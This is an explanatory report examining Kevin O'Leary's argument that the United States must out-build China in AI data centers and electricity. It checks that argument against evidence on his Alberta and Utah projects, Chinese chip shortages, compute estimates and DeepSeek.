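# Kevin O'Leary's case that the United States must out-build China in AI infrastructure

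## What O'Leary argues and what O'Leary is building

Kevin O'Leary is a Canadian businessman who chairs O'Leary Ventures and is known to American viewers as an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*. O'Leary argues that the United States must add electricity and data centers faster than China does, or lose the contest over artificial intelligence and with it the lead in wealth and military power. O'Leary also co-founded O'Leary Digital, which plans two very large data center campuses, one in Alberta, Canada, and one in Utah.

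A data center is a building full of computers that run around the clock, handling things like email, bank transfers and stored photographs. An AI data center is built for heavier computing. The Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta* explains that it houses thousands of specialized chips that operate together as one giant computer, training AI models and answering people's questions. The computing power those chips supply is usually called compute. How much compute a company or country has depends mainly on the number and quality of its chips.

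Electricity matters because every chip draws power constantly and turns nearly all of it into heat, which electric cooling equipment must remove. Developers therefore describe a big campus by its power supply in gigawatts (billions of watts) rather than by its floor area. If a modern AI chip takes roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, one gigawatt can run about half a million chips. O'Leary's Utah campus could draw 7.5 gigawatts at full size, which the Utah television station FOX 13 equates with the entire state's consumption.

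### From electricity to winning wars

O'Leary makes the argument in pieces, mostly on television. Taken together, his claims are that electricity and quick permits give a country data centers, data centers give it compute, compute gives it the best AI, and the best AI gives it economic and military supremacy.

O'Leary stated the first step of this argument most clearly in a late 2025 interview on Fox's *One Nation*. "They don't have to deal with permitting," O'Leary said of the Chinese, according to Fox News. Permitting means the official approvals a developer needs before building a data center, power plant or power line. O'Leary described a Chinese leader ordering a huge facility and getting it within a year, while a North American developer spends seven years on approvals. O'Leary then moved directly to the second step, saying that as a result "we're falling behind in just the capacity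 to compute."

O'Leary's slogan for the third link, from the same interview, is "Power equals AI, and I mean electricity." It leaves out the chips and the researchers who decide what to do with them, both of which are also needed to produce a finished model. O'Leary gave a fuller version in June 2026, telling Fox News that the Chinese are "getting more power sooner" and then building data centers in which to train their own AI.

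O'Leary supplied the last link in the argument in the same June interview. "The country that has the best AI will have the best economy," he said, adding that it would also have the best military, which would "win all the wars because it's going robotically." He gave little other reasoning there for why better software would lead to victory. Unlike the first link, which can be checked against statistics on how fast the two countries build power plants, the claim about wars is a forecast, and O'Leary did not say how large a lead in AI would be enough or how long it would have to last.

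### How the emphasis has moved

In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot was in the news, O'Leary warned about Chinese software. Over that year his focus shifted to electricity, and by the *One Nation* interview he was talking mostly about that.

In 2026 O'Leary turned to obstacles at home. In an April interview with Scripps News, summarized in KOAA's *'They're our adversary'*, O'Leary said that China is building power much faster "because they don't have to worry about the permitting." O'Leary also began responding to complaints from people who live near data centers, saying in April that heavy water use was a problem of ten years ago and in June that worries about heat, noise and water were twenty years out of date. In May, Fortune (2026) reported O'Leary's suggestion that online misinformation from China might be driving the opposition in Utah. O'Leary continued to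 warn about China, saying on a Fox radio program in August that they were "nervous" about the growth of Chinese data centers and wanted the United States to keep building (Rolfsen, 2026, *THESE DUDES HAVE A PLAN*).

O'Leary's chain of argument stayed the same throughout, but his answer to who or what stands in America's way changed. The timing of that change fits his own business plans rather well. The Utah project went before county officials in the spring of 2026, and from then on local opponents were a practical problem for O'Leary as well as a national one.

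In late November 2026, after the chip company Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, O'Leary admitted misjudging how far President Trump would intervene in corporate decisions that the administration ties to the AI race. "I was wrong," O'Leary said, as quoted in International Business Times' *Kevin O'Leary Admits He Was Wrong About Trump's AI Push* (2026). O'Leary did not retract any claims about electricity or China.

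### What O'Leary asks for

O'Leary's requests follow from the first link in the argument. O'Leary wants faster permits, and was in Washington in April 2026 to press for looser restrictions on data centers. O'Leary is fairly flexible about the energy source. Most of the power would come from natural gas turbines for now, with some solar and batteries, and "hopefully nuclear power one day," as O'Leary told Fox News. The Utah campus would generate its own electricity using gas from a pipeline, so the developer would not have to wait for a utility to build a power plant. Fox News' *Kevin O'Leary discusses Utah AI data center project to rival China* presents this arrangement as a way to speed up permitting.

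Above all, O'Leary opposes a pause, arguing that if the United States slows down, China could overtake it in the long run. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centers, to last until Congress has a framework for addressing AI's harms. If O'Leary's argument holds, it is a serious objection to the bill, because a moratorium would block the first step he calls for, building data centers.

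Federal policy already favors O'Leary's position. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to reduce the regulatory burdens that slow data center construction. But the resistance to O'Leary's own projects has come largely from a county referendum drive, Utah water law, and a First Nation's case in the Alberta courts, none of which an order to federal agencies can settle.

### Wonder Valley, Alberta

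O'Leary announced the first campus, Wonder Valley, in December 2024, to be built about 40 kilometers south of Grande Prairie. Weisberg (2026), in *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*, reports a capacity of 7.5 gigawatts and a cost of $70 billion. MacPherson (2026), in *O'Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews*, gives the capacity as nine gigawatts. At $70 billion, Wonder Valley would cost about five times as much as a project of a little over $13 billion now under construction in Sturgeon County, which the provincial government describes as the largest AI data center investment in Canadian history.

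Very little of Wonder Valley exists. O'Leary Digital has signed an agreement to buy land from the local municipality, and MacPherson (2026), in *'Release the O'Leary Files'*, reported in September that a resident was demanding to see its details. The site has since received a new planning designation. Heer (2026), in *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought*, quotes a feature by Josh Dzieza in *The Verge* reporting that the project has no publicly announced tenant and, according to the municipality's planning department, no permit applications.

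Dzieza argues that developers need to attract tenants who want to move quickly, which pushes them to announce projects at their maximum theoretical size, as if they were ready to build. Many such projects come to little or nothing, so the 7.5 gigawatts is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, described a "chicken-and-egg problem." A developer cannot finance a data center without an anchor tenant, in practice one of the hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that run cloud computing on a vast scale. But the hyperscalers care about speed, so they want land, power and permits in place before they talk. Palandjian said they now ask for a path to switching on the first buildings by mid-2028.

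It also complicates the complaint about permits. Approvals matter to a developer in this position because they help attract a tenant. But nearly two years after the announcement, nobody had filed the applications, so the municipality could hardly have been holding them up.

Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has gone to court three times over Wonder Valley. In 2025 it challenged the project's water licence, in a case due for a hearing in December 2026. In September 2026 it challenged the province's decision to exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment, and in October it challenged the consultation, in which the province gave the First Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans. O'Leary asks governments for this kind of exemption and short deadline, but here both have become grounds for litigation. Weisberg reports that legal experts think an assessment could have prevented the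 court battles. One project can't show that lighter permitting is slower in general, but this one shows that removing an approval step doesn't necessarily remove the dispute the step was meant to handle.

### The Stratos Project, Utah

The second campus, which O'Leary also calls Wonder Valley, would be built in remote Box Elder County in northern Utah. The original plan covered 40,000 acres, or more than 60 square miles. A state agency, the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), created the project area, and the county commission approved the project on May 4, 2026, in front of a crowd of protesters.

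Within a month the president of the state senate, Stuart Adams, had demanded a much smaller footprint. FOX 13 reported that O'Leary agreed in a letter to remove 19,430 acres, leaving a little over 20,000. But the Utah Senate's *O'Leary Concedes to President Adams' Demands* (2026) announces a reduction of 75 percent. The figures differ because only about 10,000 of the remaining acres are for the data center campus itself. O'Leary told The Salt Lake Tribune that the rest would stay as open land between buildings, possibly with solar panels or batteries on it.

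The power figures are harder to reconcile. In June the full project was planned at 7.5 gigawatts. In August *Kevin O'Leary admits he 'screwed up' his giant Utah data centre plan* (Dina, 2026) reported that O'Leary had admitted botching the messaging and had scaled the project back from nine gigawatts to one. On October 1, however, KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported that the first phase would be 1.5 gigawatts and the total could reach nine. Two weeks later the developers filed a water application. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* reported that it describes eleven clusters of data center buildings and 7.5 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. The single gigawatt may have been just the first phase. Either way, O'Leary has given up half the land without any lasting cut in the planned power.

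O'Leary told FOX 13 in June that the first phase, then planned at 1.4 gigawatts, would cost $15 billion, which he would raise by borrowing and by selling shares in the data center company. Hyperscalers would then in effect fund the campus by signing leases of around 20 years. O'Leary named no tenants ("We're in a negotiation") but has said that the US military and other government agencies could be among them. FOX 13 compared the $15 billion with industry estimates of $35 billion to $50 billion for building a data center. Part of the gap may be the chips, the most expensive part of an AI data center, which tenants can buy and install themselves. If so, O'Leary would supply only the building and the electricity. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, said the plan's main risk is that one of the hyperscalers fails before its long lease runs out.

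At the start of October, the project was in pre-development and the subject of three lawsuits. *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights* (Martin, 2026) describes a suit by the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents against the officials who approved the plan. Other residents appealed after the county attorney ruled against their attempt to put the project to a vote, and the validity of MIDA's board is also being challenged. O'Leary said in July that the company was "full steam ahead." MIDA, however, had paused because the developers had not yet submitted anything for it to act on.

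Water is now the immediate obstacle. The developers withdrew an earlier application in the face of public opposition, according to Banta (2026), *Kevin O'Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*. They filed a second one in October. They want to use water that a ranch has long used for irrigation, and they say the campus will consume no new water and will probably send more to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, told KSL that this would require a water-to-power ratio 10 to 100 times better than that of today's best plants. The state engineer had received more than 900 formal protests by the December 1 deadline, including one from Utah's Division of Wildlife Resources, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026).

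A decision can take up to 18 months, and the losing side can then go to court. If the engineer takes the full 18 months, the decision will come around mid-2028, which is when Palandjian says tenants want their first buildings running. The project also needs other permits, and state legislators are planning new rules for data centers.

### O'Leary's stake

"The only reason I'm pursuing this is we're competing with the Chinese," O'Leary said in April. That cannot be the only reason, because O'Leary Digital hopes to collect rent on both campuses for decades, and the older one is outside the United States. There may be further sites. *Table for 1%, Your Permit Is Ready*, an opinion newsletter by Byron that is hostile to the Utah project, relays a January 2026 interview with the cryptocurrency outlet CoinDesk. In it, O'Leary spoke of controlling 26,000 acres, half in Alberta and half in places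 O'Leary would not name, all going through permitting. The newsletter also mentions a stake in Bitzero, a bitcoin mining company. The account is secondhand, but it fits what O'Leary has said elsewhere about preparing land and power before finding a tenant.

O'Leary's commercial interests align closely with his argument. Faster permits would make his land easier to lease, and a moratorium could stop both projects. If electricity decides who has the best AI, he is selling the scarcest good in the industry. The military link also has a commercial side, because he hopes to have defense agencies as tenants.

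O'Leary's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute any of them. Whether China adds power faster than the United States doesn't depend on who profits from saying so, and someone who believed the whole argument might well invest in data centers because of it. The step from having electricity to having compute needs the most checking, because that part of the argument is also his sales pitch.

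## Does China's lead in electricity give it a lead in compute?

O'Leary is right that China has far more electricity than the United States and is adding it much faster. But on the best current estimate, China has about a seventh as much AI compute. His argument doesn't really allow for this, because it assumes that electricity determines how much compute a country ends up with, when compute also depends on chips.

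### Eleven months against seven years

On *One Nation*, O'Leary compared seven years of North American permitting with a 1.4-gigawatt Chinese site built in 11 months, according to Fox News. He did not name the site, and the Chinese campuses whose construction is well documented were built more slowly and are much smaller. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from Epoch AI, which tracks data centers by satellite, reports that crews were clearing land at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running 20 months later. By August 2026 the campus had 170 megawatts for its computers, or perhaps 240 including cooling. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) reports that a campus in Hebei province took 20 months to reach 169 megawatts.

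The closest match to O'Leary's description is the Envision Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. It opened in August 2026 and is meant to reach two gigawatts, according to *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. But that total is only planned, and the campus opened more than half a year after O'Leary spoke.

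American sites are built faster than O'Leary implies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The low end of that range is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the best-documented project resembling O'Leary's Chinese example. Its builder, Elon Musk's xAI, projected that it would take 12 months.

These timelines start with land clearing, so they leave out any earlier wait for approvals. That wait can be long, but seven years cannot be typical. If it were, the developers of today's gigawatt campuses would have applied for their permits around 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

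The seven years may really be the time it takes to build a power line. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. A developer who needs a new line may wait that long, but many avoid the wait by generating power on site, as O'Leary plans to do in Utah. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, runs on its own natural gas plant at first and connects to the grid later (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*).

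Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a similar comparison. According to the data center company Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, he said that an American data center takes about three years to build, while the Chinese can build a hospital in a weekend. Three years is toward the slow end of Epoch AI's range. The hospital illustrates how fast China can build, but it doesn't show how long a data center takes there, and the Huawei and Alibaba campuses took much longer.

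O'Leary also said in a Fox Business interview that the United States faced demand for 45 gigawatts and had only five under construction, according to Sportskeeda. He gave no source there, and the five gigawatts could refer to power plants or data centers. The demand figure is high but not absurd, since Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. If he meant data centers, the five-gigawatt figure is now badly out of date. The five largest campuses in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), all American and all under way, should together have about nine gigawatts for their computers by 2028.

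### How far ahead China is in electricity

O'Leary's case is much stronger on national totals. Yew and Wen report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. That year it also added more than three times France's total generating capacity. France has roughly 150 gigawatts, so China added upward of 450, while the United States has recently been adding about 50 a year. China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts by 2030.

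Two-thirds of that planned growth is renewable, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity a year than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear plant, so the ratio of electricity generated is a fairer guide than the ratio of capacity added. Even so, a 1.4-gigawatt campus running nonstop would use only about 0.1 percent of China's electricity.

China also has spare generating capacity. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, said in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never dropped below 80 to 100 percent. American regional grids typically run with about 15 percent, so a few large data centers can strain them. Fishman said Chinese planners see data centers as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply" and can use idle coal plants if renewables fall short.

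Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, reported after touring Chinese AI hubs in 2025 that people there treat energy as a "solved problem." Ma told Roytburg that she was not an energy expert and was relying on meetings and conversations with insiders. Fishman's figures are consistent with her account.

Government policy helps too. Since 2021 a national programme called East Data, West Computing has steered data centers away from the crowded eastern cities and toward regions with cheap land, wind and sunshine. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives its target as 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that in one such place, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, power costs as little as 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour and the weather is cold enough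 to cool servers for nearly ten months of the year. Xinhua is the state news agency and has an incentive to be upbeat, but cheap power and cold weather are plausible in Inner Mongolia.

Meanwhile, American developers are waiting for critical grid components, whose delivery times have doubled in three years. The United States imports many of its transformers, some of them from China. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that it had AI chips "sitting in inventory" because it couldn't find enough power to run them (Nolan, 2025, *Is China about to win the AI race?*). This is the best single piece of evidence for O'Leary's case, because more electricity would have immediately meant more compute.

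### Turning gigawatts into compute

Microsoft could have used more power because it already had the chips. In general, the compute a site supplies depends on five things:

compute = site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per chip × performance per chip × share of time in use

Overhead is the extra electricity for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a hyperscaler's site needs about 1.2 times the power its computers use, and other sites 1.4 times. Analysts usually measure performance in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

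O'Leary's 1.4-gigawatt site is a convenient example because an overhead factor of 1.4 leaves one gigawatt for the computers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, at 0.76. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100. The power per chip below, which includes the chip's share of the server's power, is Epoch AI's estimate of site power divided by the number of chips, using Colossus 2 for Nvidia and Horinger for Huawei.

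| | Nvidia B200/B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 2.1 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Chips in the site | 476,000 | 667,000 | 556,000 |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Compute at full use (H100-equivalents) | 1,190,000 | 507,000 | 278,000 |
| Compute at 70% use | 833,000 | 355,000 | 195,000 |

With the same electricity, the Nvidia site supplies more than twice as much compute as one full of 910Cs, and about four times as much as one full of 950DTs.

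Epoch AI explains that Huawei's newer chip does worse because the 950's processors are smaller. It says Huawei probably shrank them because the Chinese factories the company now relies on produce too many defects in large ones. The 950DT looks better on other measures, such as how fast it moves data in and out of memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that H100-equivalents leave out memory and software, both of which affect what a chip can do in practice.

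The 70 percent in the last row is the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate that data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their full power on average. Software probably widens the gap. Huawei's chips may well get less done while running, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

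O'Leary could reply that a country with plenty of electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Huawei already does something like this. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. On the figures above, a Chinese developer could match the Nvidia site with a 3.3-gigawatt site full of 910Cs, and the extra two gigawatts would be a negligible addition to China's electricity demand.

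But that developer would need nearly 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, so matching one large American site would take more than a year of Huawei's output.

### China's chip shortage

Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million, about 25 times as many. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

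The main obstacle this year is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Before the United States restricted sales of this memory in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million stacks from foreign suppliers. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use a slower kind. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

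More memory wouldn't fully solve the problem, because US export controls also keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors in the same area as Nvidia's can. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's current production, 880,000, since a hundred times that is several times Nvidia's 2026 total. The two sources are much closer if one counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, for which Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at nearly 200 times. Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get, and *Huawei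 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad in September 2026 for that reason.

All of Huawei's 2026 chips together would need between three and four gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. Nvidia's would need 15 gigawatts or more, much of it in the United States. American companies have enough chips to run short of power, which largely explains why their executives complain about electricity and Chinese executives don't.

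### Who has the compute

An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies only a little over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

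China's true share could be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because China discloses so little about them. Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, which US rules generally allow. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This complicates O'Leary's argument, because these companies have some of the world's most plentiful electricity at home but still go abroad to get access to chips.

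Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm Rhodium Group in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, similarly rate China ahead in energy. They rate the G7+, their name for a group of advanced economies, dominant in both chips and cloud computing.

Data center counts also favor the United States, but they are poor evidence for either side. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 American data centers. Fox News' *US adversary turns up the heat on America's AI lead* (2026) compares that with 449 in China and repeats Stanford's caution that the count ignores size, computing capacity and use. A small server building counts the same as Colossus 2. Definitions also vary. Hanso gives China 633 large data centers in 2023, while the Stanford count gives it 449 of any size two years later. AI compute is also highly concentrated. In September 2026, Epoch AI's tracker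 covered 86 sites that held an estimated 44 percent of the world's total.

A finished building also may not hold working computers. Developers have built 720,000 server racks at Ulanqab's main industrial zone and have 460,000 in operation, according to *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026). Some of the other 260,000 may be new. But chips are so scarce that China could keep winning the construction contest O'Leary describes and still have few chips to put in the buildings.

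### Will power hold the United States back?

Electricity supply hasn't held the United States back much so far. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Electricity costs far less than the chips it powers. At Ulanqab's price, a year's electricity for the 1.4-gigawatt Nvidia site would cost about $450 million, while the chips, at roughly $40,000 each, would cost $19 billion. An American developer who paid double for power would spend an extra $450 million a year, a little over 2 percent of the chip bill. Developers can therefore afford expensive stopgaps such as on-site gas turbines, and it would often make little sense to leave the chips idle while waiting for cheaper power.

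Even well-funded projects face waiting lists for turbines and transformers, and local residents can refuse to host them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists local opposition among the risks to that project, noting that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers. OpenAI says the United States can't keep its AI advantage if the "electron gap" with China persists, though it has an obvious interest in saying so because it wants to build data centers quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank with no data centers to build, argued in an older report that staying at the forefront would probably require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, and doubted that the country could build fast enough. The largest campus Epoch AI now tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts for its computers in 2028.

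Power could matter more in the 2030s. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China may have learned to make advanced chip-making machines, and American power shortages may have worsened. This is the strongest case for O'Leary's position, but it depends on China solving its chip problem first. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

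## DeepSeek, Chinese technology and the sale of American chips

DeepSeek became famous because it seemed to have found a way around China's chip shortage. On January 20, 2025, the company released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering and came close to the best American models of the time. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million.

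A week later American technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia alone lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, according to Soap Central's *"WAKE UP" Kevin O'Leary comments on Deepseek AI and China-US relations*. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that DeepSeek's claims put the supposed advantages of American AI companies in doubt. If a good model needed few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them and developers would need fewer data centers.

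O'Leary responded within days on Fox, on Brian Kilmeade's radio program and in the Daily Mail. In his Daily Mail article, *China has fired the first shot in the AI wars* (2025), he wrote that "artificial intelligence translates to military supremacy." He was therefore already making this claim, the final step in his argument, before he began talking mainly about electricity.

### Checking O'Leary's claims about DeepSeek

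O'Leary doubted the $6 million figure for DeepSeek. The article describes it as the price of DeepSeek's chips and compares it with the $3 billion that OpenAI spent on training and developing models in 2024. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculates the figure by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That covers only the final training run, and the report says it excludes earlier research and experiments. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI's $3 billion was a year's spending on many models, so the two figures aren't comparable. O'Leary was right that nobody could build a DeepSeek for $6 million, but the figure is believable as the rental cost of the final training run.

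O'Leary also suspected that DeepSeek had evaded American sanctions to get the most advanced chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 slowed down to comply with US rules, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s it couldn't talk about, according to Soap Central. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated a similar total, but counted a mix of H100s and the weaker models Nvidia made for China. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia disputed this. The suspicion looks reasonable, though DeepSeek could have trained V3 on legal chips and still owned smuggled ones.

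The evidence for the third claim is weaker. O'Leary told Kilmeade that the Chinese Communist Party subsidized DeepSeek, according to Fox News Radio. At the time, DeepSeek's known backer was High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A Chinese company can benefit from state support in less visible ways, such as cheap electricity, but the public record did not establish the subsidy O'Leary alleged.

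O'Leary wrote that DeepSeek's app "scrapes your emails and personal data," adding "from what I can tell." According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek collected users' email addresses, everything they typed into the chatbot and their keystroke patterns, and stored the data in China. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with users' chats in it. *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025) reported that hidden code could send user data to a Chinese telecom company. South Korea's privacy regulator later concluded that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts abroad without their consent. None of these findings shows the app reading anyone's inbox, so O'Leary overstated the point about emails, but his general warning about privacy was sound.

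O'Leary advised using DeepSeek, if at all, on "the same burner phone that I use for Chinese-owned TikTok," as quoted in RadarOnline's *'Shark Tank' Star Issues Urgent Warning to EVERY American* (2025). Many governments also restricted their own staff's use of it. The US Navy, NASA and Congress banned DeepSeek from their devices, and Italy blocked the app for the public, according to GZERO Media.

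A spare phone protects against the app, which sends data to DeepSeek's servers. It matters little for the model itself, which an American company can run on its own computers without sending anything to China. Microsoft and Amazon were already offering the model to their cloud customers. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media that publishing a model openly makes access to it much harder to restrict. Keeping Chinese apps out of the United States would therefore not end the use of Chinese models there.

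### Does cheaper training weaken the case for building?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of today's AI, drew the conclusion most awkward for O'Leary. He argued in *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek* (2025) that continuing the $500 billion Stargate plan might make little sense after DeepSeek, and that the money might do more good in developing reliable new techniques that rivals would find hard to copy.

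The usual reply is that efficiency makes each chip more valuable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that when training gets cheaper, AI companies spend the savings on training a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said that everyone would prefer more compute for training and experiments, and that American companies were better placed to get it, according to Soap Central.

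The reply is easier to assess with a simple formula:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. If a Chinese company with 100,000 chips halves the compute needed for training, its chips can do the work of 200,000. But if an American rival with 700,000 chips learns the method, its chips can do the work of 1.4 million, and the ratio is still seven to one. To close the gap through efficiency alone, Chinese companies would need methods seven times as efficient as the American ones, and they would have to keep them secret. DeepSeek published its methods, and Marcus himself described them as easily copied.

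American developers evidently didn't decide that they needed less. The largest AI data centers kept growing just as fast after DeepSeek's release.

Still, efficiency matters more than O'Leary's slogan "Power equals AI" suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. If all the chips at a site could work on one run, O'Leary's hypothetical 1.4-gigawatt site full of Nvidia chips would finish 10^26 operations in about three days, and Huawei's 170-megawatt campus at Horinger would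 take about six weeks.

By those numbers, China has enough chips and power to train a model of that size several times a year. But a lab also needs compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and to serve customers once the model is finished. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spends heavily on compute and Amodei favors strict limits on chip sales to China, so neither is neutral, but Kaplan's numbers on training don't fit the company's reputation for needing enormous sites. Given those numbers, O'Leary has a decent case for building many data centers and a weaker one for treating electricity as a measure of who has the best AI.

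### What O'Leary wants kept out

O'Leary objects to Chinese apps mainly because of who controls the code and the data. In an Instagram post about DeepSeek, he called TikTok and Lemon8, both owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, "Trojan horses for data collection" and asked whether China would ever let Americans do the same there.

The TikTok bid shows what O'Leary would accept instead. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. O'Leary joined a group led by the billionaire Frank McCourt that offered to buy the business without the Chinese recommendation algorithm and rebuild it on American software. He was more conciliatory about TikTok's owners than about its code. He told Kilmeade that the bidders had to appeal to the existing shareholders, some of them American, and that the sale was an interesting opportunity for the two competing nations to cooperate.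 The bid failed, and in January 2026 a joint venture led by Oracle and two investment firms took control of the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent.

A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that by banning Chinese apps, the United States loses chances to learn from and compete with them, and may end up with its own "Great Firewall". That argument is stronger for a model that anyone can inspect than for an app that sends data to China.

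O'Leary also wants Chinese companies off American stock exchanges. In his *Opening Statement* to a joint congressional hearing in April 2025, he asked Congress to delist companies affiliated with the Communist Party until China treats Western businesses equally. He objected that Americans who buy shares in Alibaba or Tencent actually own a contractual claim through a company in the Cayman Islands. Two days later, he valued the shares he wanted delisted at $500 billion to $700 billion, according to Fox Business' *Kevin O'Leary suggests China gets a taste of its own medicine*. In March, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had counted 286 Chinese companies on the major American exchanges, worth a total of $1.1 trillion.

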